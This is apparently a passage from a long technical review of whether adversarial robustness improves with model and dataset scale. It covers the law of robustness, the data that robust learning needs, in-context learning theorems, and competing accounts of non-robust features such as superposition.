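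The constants matter too. Peter's version states them all, and it multiplies the square root by at most 1/512, so the 14 in the table becomes less than 0.03. A limit that low rules out nothing of interest. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, and the true limit may be much higher, but at this scale the law is useful only as a guide to how the quantities trade off.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters under the law. This is much closer than the old rule of one parameter per example. But those networks had adversarial training, so the comparison can't show that size alone would have made them robust.

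### Would much larger models be enough?

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models might be missing only because nobody has trained a large enough network, an optimistic reading that they call highly speculative. Counting 14 million images in the full ImageNet collection, they estimate that a robust model needs at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The largest robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. A bolder version of the argument adds that attackers have broken nearly every defence built for small networks, as one would expect if small networks were impossible to defend.

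The failure of small models is not evidence that large ones will succeed. In measurements so far, adversarial training has also raised robust accuracy far more than extra size or ordinary data have. Some current systems already exceed the largest parameter count in the table. One is Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and was usually misled by the altered photographs of Nie and colleagues. This is not a clean test, because the model learned from far more data than ImageNet and many of its parameters handle language, but the result does not support the optimistic reading.

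The law gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a model near that minimum. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth solution with about $nd$ parameters exists by placing a smooth bump on every training example, with its height equal to the correct label. This function fits the training set perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero for any image far from all the training images, so it would be useless as a classifier.

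Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that two models can both satisfy the law's condition and end up with opposite results. They measured sensitivity at a new test input $z$:

$$S(z) = \|z\|_2\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|_2$$

This number measures how far the output can move when a small attack can change the input by a fixed fraction of its length. In a robust model, it stays near a constant as the amount of data and the input dimension grow.

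Their first model is a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values while training adjusts only the second. For a wide class of activation functions, including tanh, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, however many parameters it has. Multiplying the data by 64 therefore doubles this lower limit. The proof assumes that the inputs have many dimensions compared with the number of examples.

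The second is a neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. If its activation function is even, giving the same output for $x$ and $-x$, the sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so size alone makes the model robust under standard training once $p$ exceeds roughly $nd$. This is the best theoretical case for expecting larger models to be more robust. However, the usual activation functions, such as ReLU, are not even, and practical networks move much further from their starting weights. Bombari and colleagues also tested random-feature models on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found much higher sensitivity with tanh than with the even function $x^2$.

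### From smooth outputs to correct answers

The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any answers. Self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant in general. A transformer can therefore satisfy the law trivially, in which case we can learn nothing about the model from it.

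They replaced the constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. For a classifier that fits noisy labels, they proved that this average is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, provided $p$ is at least $n$ and the data satisfy isoperimetry and some milder conditions. This bound is the reciprocal of the one in the old law, so large distances again require about $nd$ parameters. The new measure is an improvement because it averages over real inputs, so one steep place far from the data no longer affects it.

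In small experiments, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks between 128 and 2,048 units wide until each network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They then perturbed each image more and more until the network's answer changed. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation needed grew with width and then levelled off. This resembles the slight gain with size in large image models, but these networks classified only about half of the test images correctly. Whether enough parameters, with suitable training, guarantee a robust classifier remains open.

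### When more data makes the limit worse

The law's lower limit on a model's Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the number of training examples, so four times as much data doubles the limit if the model stays the same size and still fits the noise. If we count every pixel value as a dimension, the limit for a model with a billion parameters rises from 14 to about 245 with 400 million images, as many as CLIP was trained on.

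That calculation assumes that the model memorises random errors in the labels of 400 million images. A model that sees each image only a few times may not memorise them, and the law doesn't apply to a model whose training error stays at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training early as a possible way around their result. A model with far fewer parameters than examples can't fit the noise. More data at a fixed model size therefore makes smooth memorisation harder, but this doesn't imply that it makes robust classification harder.

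Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, asked what remains of the law if nothing is known about the data except that they lie in a bounded region. The dimension drops out, and the limit becomes

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

For a billion parameters and 1.28 million images, this weaker limit is about 0.04, too low to rule out robustness. Wu and colleagues conclude that about one parameter per example may be enough to fit some data robustly, and mention that networks with $10^7$ to $10^8$ parameters can do so on ImageNet. The stronger limit still holds for data that satisfy isoperimetry, but nobody knows how closely real photographs satisfy it.

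They also proved that $L \gtrsim n^{1/d}$ however many parameters the model has. With enough examples in a bounded region, some will be close neighbours with different noisy labels, and any function that fits them all must be steep. Wu and colleagues summarise this as big data hurting robustness, but the lower bound becomes large only with an unrealistic amount of data. Even with an effective dimension of 40, a billion images give a bound of only 1.7, and reaching 14 would take about $10^{46}$ images.

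Neither limit concerns robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a start on it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, $\hat R_0$ the model's squared error on unaltered training data and $\rho$ the attacker's budget. An attack can move the output by at most $L\rho$, so the training error under attack is at most

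$$\left(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\right)^2$$

No model can have an error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, even without an attack. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the training error is 0.16 and $L\rho$ is 0.05. The training error under attack is then at most about 0.20, while the error on new data is at least 0.25. So a model can look robust on its training set because it has memorised that set smoothly.

More and colleagues used this gap to recover the same $n^{1/d}$ limit for all smooth functions taken together. For functions with small error, the limit also depends on the attacker's budget. Neither result includes the number of parameters, so the link gives no reason to expect larger models to do better on new images.

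### When robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied learning rather than memorisation. In their main example, two classes of points in $d$ dimensions are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where the entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1. Each entry of a data point has random noise of size $\sigma$, about $d^{1/4}$, so any single entry is very weak evidence of the class.

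One labelled example is enough to classify new points with an error of at most 1%. The learner uses the example as its weights, reversing their signs if the example comes from the second class. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier sums $d$ products, while the weak clues accumulate.

An attacker can stop the cancellation by moving every entry by $\epsilon$, which lowers the score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. With one example, the noise makes that sum about $d\sigma$, so the attack removes about $\epsilon d\sigma$ from a score of about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack stops working once $\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is well below 1, which requires $n$ to be about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

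Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, even the best possible learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack. For a fixed perturbation budget $\epsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much data as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor. For a 224×224 color image, $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, but the proof assumes data drawn from two Gaussians, and photographs don't follow that distribution.

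The extra examples don't all need labels. According to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), one labelled example is sufficient in the same Gaussian problem if there are enough unlabelled ones. This is consistent with experiments on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled photographs have helped adversarial training.

The size of the penalty depends on the data. In a second example, every entry is +1 or −1, much like the pixels of handwritten digits, which are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds every entry to the nearer value, it erases a small attack, and one example is enough again. This may be why robustness came much sooner for handwritten digits than for photographs. Adversarially trained networks can overfit badly on CIFAR-10, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that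 the dataset may be too small.

In the Gaussian example, ordinary averaging becomes robust with enough data, even without adversarial training, because more examples correct the errors in the weights that made it fragile. More examples do not help when the data themselves contain features that are useful for predicting the label but that small perturbations can change, as in the toy problem of Ilyas and colleagues.

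### Two theorems about learning from a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Two papers from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about how robust it is. Both analyse linear transformers, a simplified design without the softmax step of ordinary attention.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers tasks with two Gaussian classes. The tasks share the same average signal $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, except that each task's data is randomly rotated. The prompt contains clean labelled examples, and the attacker alters only the new input to be classified. The attack budget limits the length of this change to less than the length of $\mu$.

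Before the rotation, the best weights for clean inputs are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The best weights under attack are

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose one feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally good clues, but the second is ten times easier to reverse. Standard training gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first, because it varies so little. That classifier gets 92% of clean inputs right, and 1.4% if an attacker may change the input by a length of 0.51. The best weights under attack favour the first feature by about five to one, and give 85% on clean inputs and 69% under attack.

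Kumano proves that standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap to the best possible robust accuracy, even with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples in each prompt. Extra layers don't close it. Adversarial pretraining closes the gap as the numbers of tasks and examples grow, provided the transformer has enough layers for the data. The model then handles new tasks without further adversarial training. Part of the loss in clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data.

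The one exception is data that vary equally in every direction that carries signal. No clue is then easier to reverse than another, and standard pretraining also gives the best robust classifier. The clouds of Schmidt and colleagues have this property, which helps explain why more data was enough there, although their attacker had a different kind of budget.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks whose classes were absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, standard pretraining gave 78.0% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy, while adversarial pretraining gave 74.6% clean and 62.4% robust accuracy.

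Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, instead tie robustness to capacity. Their linear transformer has one layer and learns to predict numbers from Gaussian inputs. The adversary does not alter an input. It shifts the whole distribution of tasks by up to a distance $\rho$, so that the model meets tasks unlike those it expected. With $m$ the width of each attention head and $N$ the number of examples in the prompt, the worst-case error is at most

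$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

For a fixed tolerated increase in error, the shift that this formula allows grows as $\sqrt m$. Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with the proof checker Lean, but $m$ enters through an assumption that wider heads make the model less sensitive. The lemma they cite for this assumption gives a bound on sensitivity that does not include $m$. The theorem therefore shows what follows if capacity reduces sensitivity, but gives little independent reason to think that it does.

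Their tests on 21 language models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters used a different attack, which flipped some of the labels in the prompt. With eight examples, the Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters tolerated 44% wrong labels, and the 3-billion one tolerated 59%. With four examples, the 7-billion model tolerated slightly less than the 3-billion one. A model that still answers correctly when about half of the labels are wrong must be relying largely on what it already knew, so these results are weak evidence about learning from the prompt.

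The two theorems are compatible because they cover different kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error when the mix of tasks shifts, while Kumano proves a minimum loss when an attacker alters the input. A larger model with standard pretraining could handle unfamiliar tasks better and still rely far too heavily on features that a small change to the input can reverse.

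## What are non-robust features, and what does each explanation predict about scale?

The patterns that make a model vulnerable to tiny changes may be real clues in the data, shortcuts that suit one way of training, fragments of things people see, or a side effect of storing many features in a small space. Experiments support each explanation, and all four could be partly true of the same network. None predicts that vulnerability will vanish as standard-trained models and their datasets grow, though some suggest it will shrink a little or change form. Few of the researchers made predictions about scale, so much of what follows about it is inferred from their results.

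### Real patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are real clues that people don't perceive. Most of their evidence comes from small photographs of everyday objects, so medical images are a useful check on this claim.

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment on five medical image datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They used PGD at 4/255 with random target classes, so the new training images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled to a radiologist.

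A network trained on these images alone scored well above chance on all five normal tests. On nine types of tissue it reached 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%, and on pneumonia it reached 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%. (These figures average the accuracy over the classes.)

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, so that they relied mainly on robust features. They tested these networks on normal images and on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression.

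| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in most collections, with pneumonia as the exception. The networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance on corrupted images. So these features do help predict the label, but many of them do so only for images like those in the training set. They can also cause errors on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that indicate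 the wrong class.

One objection is that visible features may leak into the training data when the target classes are random. Mouton and colleagues did not run the stricter version of the experiment, in which the visible features of each class always point to the same wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and got 43.7% accuracy. On the same dataset, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.4%, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports 21.9%. A network that used only the visible features would score below 10%, so the effect is real, but its size evidently depends a lot on the details of training.

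Mouton and colleagues used small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They expect similar trends in vision transformers and at higher resolution, but make no other predictions about newer models.

The rest is inference. If these features are useful clues, a larger network should learn more of them, because they raise accuracy. Training on more images from the same source shouldn't change that, since the clues remain valid. Training on more varied images might, because a clue that fails on a different scanner stops being useful once the training set covers many scanners.

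But varied training data can only stop a model from relying on patterns that ordinary variation breaks. A pattern that survives blur and new cameras, and reverses only under a change computed for that model, would still help on every training image. This fits the DINOv2 results, where larger models failed far less often than smaller ones under visible changes but almost as often under PGD.

### Patterns tied to one way of training

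A feature can predict labels without meaning anything. If somebody stamped the same small mark on every picture of a ship, a classifier would learn the mark and identify ships very well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that non-robust features resemble such marks. It proposes a stricter test, in which a real feature has to be useful under several ways of training.

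They built robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, using the features of supervised networks as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then trained models on each version in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training. The others used no labels: contrastive learning matches two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Finally they trained a simple linear classifier on top of each model's features and calculated

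$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on one kind of feature}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

Their headline figure is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.134 for non-robust features and 0.672 for robust ones. At a ratio of 0.307, a method that normally reaches 80% accuracy would reach about 25%, where guessing gives 10%. The drop came from changing the training method. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 in a diffusion model, while robust features had 0.880 and 0.861.

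Self-supervised models also have their own non-robust features. Li and colleagues extracted these features from each kind of model and trained the other kinds on them. The table gives the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked patches | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-patch model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
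| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of features worked best for the method it came from, although the masked-patch features worked almost equally well for contrastive learning. Similarly, a 4/255 attack on the contrastive objective alone lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification loss lowered it to under 1%.

The obvious objection is that the self-supervised methods never saw the labels. In the non-robust dataset, a faint pattern goes with the label while the visible picture shows something else. A model trained to fill in missing patches will learn the visible picture, because it accounts for nearly all of the pixel values. The model scores poorly because its training objective does little to reward learning the pattern, which may still predict the label well. The table above partly answers this objection, since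 these methods do learn faint patterns that help with their own objectives. Part of the disagreement is also about what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, while Li and colleagues require more than that.

Results from larger models give a stronger reason for doubt. Altered pictures made with DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions, misled GPT-4o about as often as pictures made with CLIP. That should hardly ever happen if each training method relied on patterns that no other method used. However, those attacks had a budget of 16/255, four times that of Li and colleagues, and the models had learned from vast collections of photographs instead of one small dataset. Either difference could explain why the patterns were more widely shared.

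For general pretraining, Li and colleagues suggest training adversarially on several objectives at once, since protection under one objective may not carry over to others. The remaining implications are inferred from their account. If each objective brings its own shortcuts, replacing labels with captions or masked patches should exchange one set for another. As this predicts, white-box attacks reduce DINOv2 and CLIP to almost zero accuracy. Combining many objectives might help if the network had to use the same features for all of them, but a large network has room for separate shortcuts for each, and fine-tuning on a labelled task can add more. On this account, the variety of objectives matters more than model size.

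### Fragments of features that people see

Non-robust features might look like noise because they are small pieces of recognisable things. A person identifies a dog by its overall shape, but a network might respond to the texture of its nose, which is present whenever the dog is and can be imitated with a tiny change to the image. Springer and colleagues describe such features as entangled with robust ones, and distinguish them from dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

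To separate the two, they trained a network on the mislabelled-looking images with random targets, where only non-robust features could help it. They also made a test set in which only robust features could help, by rebuilding each test image from an adversarially trained network's internal features, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their robust dataset. A network that had learned only artefacts should do no better than chance on this test set, because the rebuilt images don't contain them.

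On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 21% to 23%, depending on how robust the guiding network was, compared with 10% for guessing. On a reduced ImageNet with nine classes, it was 24% to 31%, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of the network's non-robust features evidently responded to the same patterns as the robust ones.

Leakage is again the main objection. Springer and colleagues controlled for it by training another network on images whose visible features pointed to a consistent wrong class. Without entanglement, this network should score below chance, but it scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the nine ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 result is only slightly above chance, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain by leakage.

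The experiment does not measure how many non-robust features are fragments. The network with random targets got 46.8% on normal CIFAR-10 images, about twice its score on the rebuilt ones. Artefacts may account for the difference, but the rebuilt images are also unusual. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to between 56% and 80% on them.

A second finding helps explain which patterns different networks share. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of test pictures rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network. Its accuracy was 79.9% when the pictures were rebuilt from the features of a network with very slight adversarial training, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1/16. If many fragments of a dog predict "dog" equally well, two networks may rely on different fragments while both responding to the larger pattern that contains them. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class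 also transferred far better when Springer and colleagues made them on the slightly robust network.

They make no prediction about scale, but they suggest why networks rely on fragments. Fragments are easy to learn, and once they have reduced the loss, little gradient remains for learning the whole shape. Extra parameters alone would not change this. More varied images probably would, since a network trained on many dogs with blurred or hidden noses needs other evidence. If so, the smallest change that fools a model should grow as the training data grows, and should look increasingly like part of the target object. The faint outlines that researchers have seen in attacks on CLIP are consistent with this, though nobody has compared such outlines across model sizes.

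### Errors specific to one network

Some adversarial examples may not involve any feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, which are blind spots that come from one network's particular weights. To find them, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four outputs. This average should change if an attack changes a real feature, but not if it exploits a bug.

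Their measure is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average output and $JS$, the Jensen–Shannon distance, gives the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The number $\rho$ is the typical distance between unaltered images of the original class and the attacker's class. A value near 1 means that the other networks see the altered picture as a real change of class, and a value near 0 means that they hardly notice it.

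The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.10, and so look like bugs.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Standard, on a robust dataset | not tested | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | not tested | not tested |
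| Adversarial | not tested | not tested | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

With standard training, few attacks succeed at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and most of those look like bugs. At 8/255, almost none of the successful attacks do. Bugs seem to need smaller changes, but when the budget is large enough, PGD mostly changes features that all the networks share. With adversarial training, the same pattern appears at larger budgets.

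The measure depends on the assumption that whatever the networks share is a feature and the rest is a bug. But networks trained on the same images in the same way could share a flaw, and one network might learn a real clue that the others missed. Crawford and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary between features and bugs, and that the measure may fail where training runs vary a lot.

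In reply, they checked it in two ways. Following an earlier experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, they made adversarial examples that fooled one network without changing the others' answers. A new network trained on these examples learned nothing useful. With random targets, it scored 11.3% on the normal test, compared with 62.0% for a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples. The examples were also unstable. After the small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of them were classified correctly again, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still classified as the attacker's class.

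Sharpness-aware training searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. It raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, apparently by removing bugs. The average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 of the brightness range (about 3 steps in 255), whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051 (13 steps). This is evidence against earlier researchers' suggestion that sharpness-aware training teaches more robust features.

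Results on the robust dataset also bear on the entanglement account. Li and colleagues found that standard training on images with only robust features gives little protection under AutoAttack, at most about 12% accuracy at 4/255 for supervised networks and much less for self-supervised ones. They concluded that data features can't be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues saw the same gap, with 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 61.6% after adversarial training, but they explain it differently. More than 90% of the successful attacks at that budget changed shared features. When they used the newly trained network to build another robust dataset, its images looked like those in a non-robust one. Standard training had evidently found fragile parts within features that were robust as a whole. If so, cleaning the training images isn't enough to make a model robust.

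Crawford and colleagues don't discuss model size. Bugs might become rarer in larger models if more capacity and data lead separate training runs to more similar solutions. That would make very small attacks harder and could explain part of the slight gain among CLIP encoders, where the median change that fooled the model was well below one brightness step at every size. It would have almost no effect at 8/255, where only 0.2% of the successful attacks on a standard network look like bugs.

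### Interference between stored features

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if they overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps seldom matter because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can alter an image so that they do.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use an arrangement that is small enough to work through by hand. A network has to decide which of three classes has the most evidence, but it can store only two numbers. It gives each class a direction in the plane:

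$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1)$$

The network multiplies each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results to get a point $h$. The score of a class is the dot product of $h$ with the class's direction.

Suppose the evidence is 0.3 for class 1, 0.5 for class 2 and 0 for class 3. Then $h$ is (0.3, 0.5), the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.14, and the network correctly answers class 2. Adding 0.15 of evidence for class 3 moves $h$ to (0.406, 0.394), and the network answers class 1. The evidence for classes 1 and 2 hasn't changed, and class 2 still has the most, so this is an adversarial example.

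The best attack changes everything at once. To raise class 1 above class 2, it moves each input $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_1 - v_2)$$

which is 1, −1 and about 1.41 for the three classes. A change with a total length of 0.10 brings the two scores level, and the evidence is then 0.35, 0.45 and 0.07, so class 2 is still the right answer. With three dimensions and no overlap, bringing the scores level takes a length of 0.14, and by then the evidence for classes 1 and 2 really is equal. An attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the right answer.

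How the directions are arranged matters, as well as how crowded they are. If $v_3$ lay halfway between the other two directions, extra evidence for class 3 would raise the other two classes' scores equally, so it would not help this attack.

### What happens when superposition varies

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a set of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was, the more features the networks represented in that layer. The researchers attacked the networks by changing each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

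Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more conventional gradient attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a clear dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. The average overlap in the robust networks was about half that in the others.

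Changing the rarity of the features also changes the data, so these networks were not all doing the same task. Stevinson and colleagues varied the crowding more directly, by changing the number of classes and the width of the narrow layer. The table gives robust accuracy for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2.

| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
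|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes is not the main cause of the fall along each row. Extra classes do make a task harder, but the network with ten classes in five dimensions got 87.2%, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions got 11.1%.

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best attack predicted from the overlaps, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overlaps also determined whether attacks transferred. Only 5% transferred when the inputs were unrelated, because separate training runs arranged the classes differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time. Similar arrangements are therefore a second possible reason, besides shared clues, why models trained on similar data fail on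 the same altered pictures.

Evidence from real networks is weaker because no one can yet adjust superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to split a model's internal activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of a standard one, which suggests that features overlap less in the adversarially trained networks. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images in the network's last stage.

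However, reduced superposition may be a result of robustness rather than its cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves more space for the rest. If so, the fragile clues described by Ilyas and colleagues would still be the problem. A 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, notes that the attack formula of Elhage and colleagues does not by itself show that superposition causes vulnerability. The best attack on any linear model follows its weights, whether or not they come from overlapping features.

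The most serious objection comes from Stevinson and colleagues' own experiments on image classifiers. They put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and widened it from 2 dimensions to 10, enough for each CIFAR-10 class to have its own.

| Width of the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
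| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Removing the crowding raised clean accuracy by more than 30 points but robust accuracy by only about 2. It also changed the form of the attacks. The overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 in the narrowest network, but 0.16 in the widest. So large overlaps explain what an attack looks like, but the network is nearly as easy to fool when the overlaps are small.

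Stevinson and colleagues reply that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it, and that an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The earlier layers of the transformer could also contain plenty of overlap that widening the last layer doesn't affect. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave open how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image models superposition explains, and Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess.

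### Do larger models have more room, or just more features?

If a model gained dimensions but kept the same features, its features would overlap less and it should become more robust. But the researchers mostly expect the number of features to grow too. Text from the internet contains very many rare but useful facts, and a larger model can store more of them. Stevinson and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries of features for larger models, and they conjecture that the mechanism persists at scale. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in language models. Even the output layer of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has only 4,096 dimensions for more than 128,000 tokens, or about 31 tokens per dimension.

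On this account, more data would not help either. Elhage and colleagues make this prediction themselves, noting that with sparse features, superposition can be the best solution even for a model trained on unlimited data. If superposition is the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off in which a model can become robust only by giving up some of what it stores.

A simplified calculation shows how a model could improve on ordinary inputs without becoming safer against an attacker. Suppose $M$ features point in random directions in $m$ dimensions. The average squared overlap between two of them is $1/m$. If $k$ other features are active at full strength in an ordinary input, they disturb the reading of any one feature by about $\sqrt{k/m}$. An attacker can nudge all of the features at once, which makes a change of a given length more effective by a factor of

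$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{M-1}{m}}$$

With 4,000 dimensions, 40,000 features and 40 of them active, the ordinary disturbance is about 0.10 and the attacker's factor is about 3.3. Doubling both the dimensions and the features lowers the disturbance to 0.07 but leaves the factor at 3.3. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* finds that the loss caused by imperfect representation falls in inverse proportion to a model's width, which fits the drop in ordinary disturbance. The result for the attacker is an inference. It assumes that an attacker can move each feature freely, which nobody can do exactly by changing pixels or words.

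Trained networks may also do better than random directions. In the toy results of Stevinson and colleagues, five dimensions were more robust than two at the same level of crowding, except when there was no crowding. Width could therefore still help, but a network does not necessarily use the width it has. When they trained a vision transformer of width 384 without a narrow layer, 95% of the variation in its internal features fitted into 29 dimensions, or as few as 6 with stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. The overlaps influenced attacks more as the number of dimensions fell.

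Pretraining also changed the arrangement. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million images, it reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. If the overlaps were the main reason attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between strongly pretrained models. But transfer attacks have succeeded on commercial systems, which suggests that transfer has not weakened, or that those attacks depend on something else the models share.

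Testing the prediction properly would require measuring the number of features per dimension and the smallest input change that fools the model, across several sizes of one model family. Sparse autoencoders give only a rough estimate of the number of features, because the estimate depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

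## Do larger or more robust vision models see more as people do?

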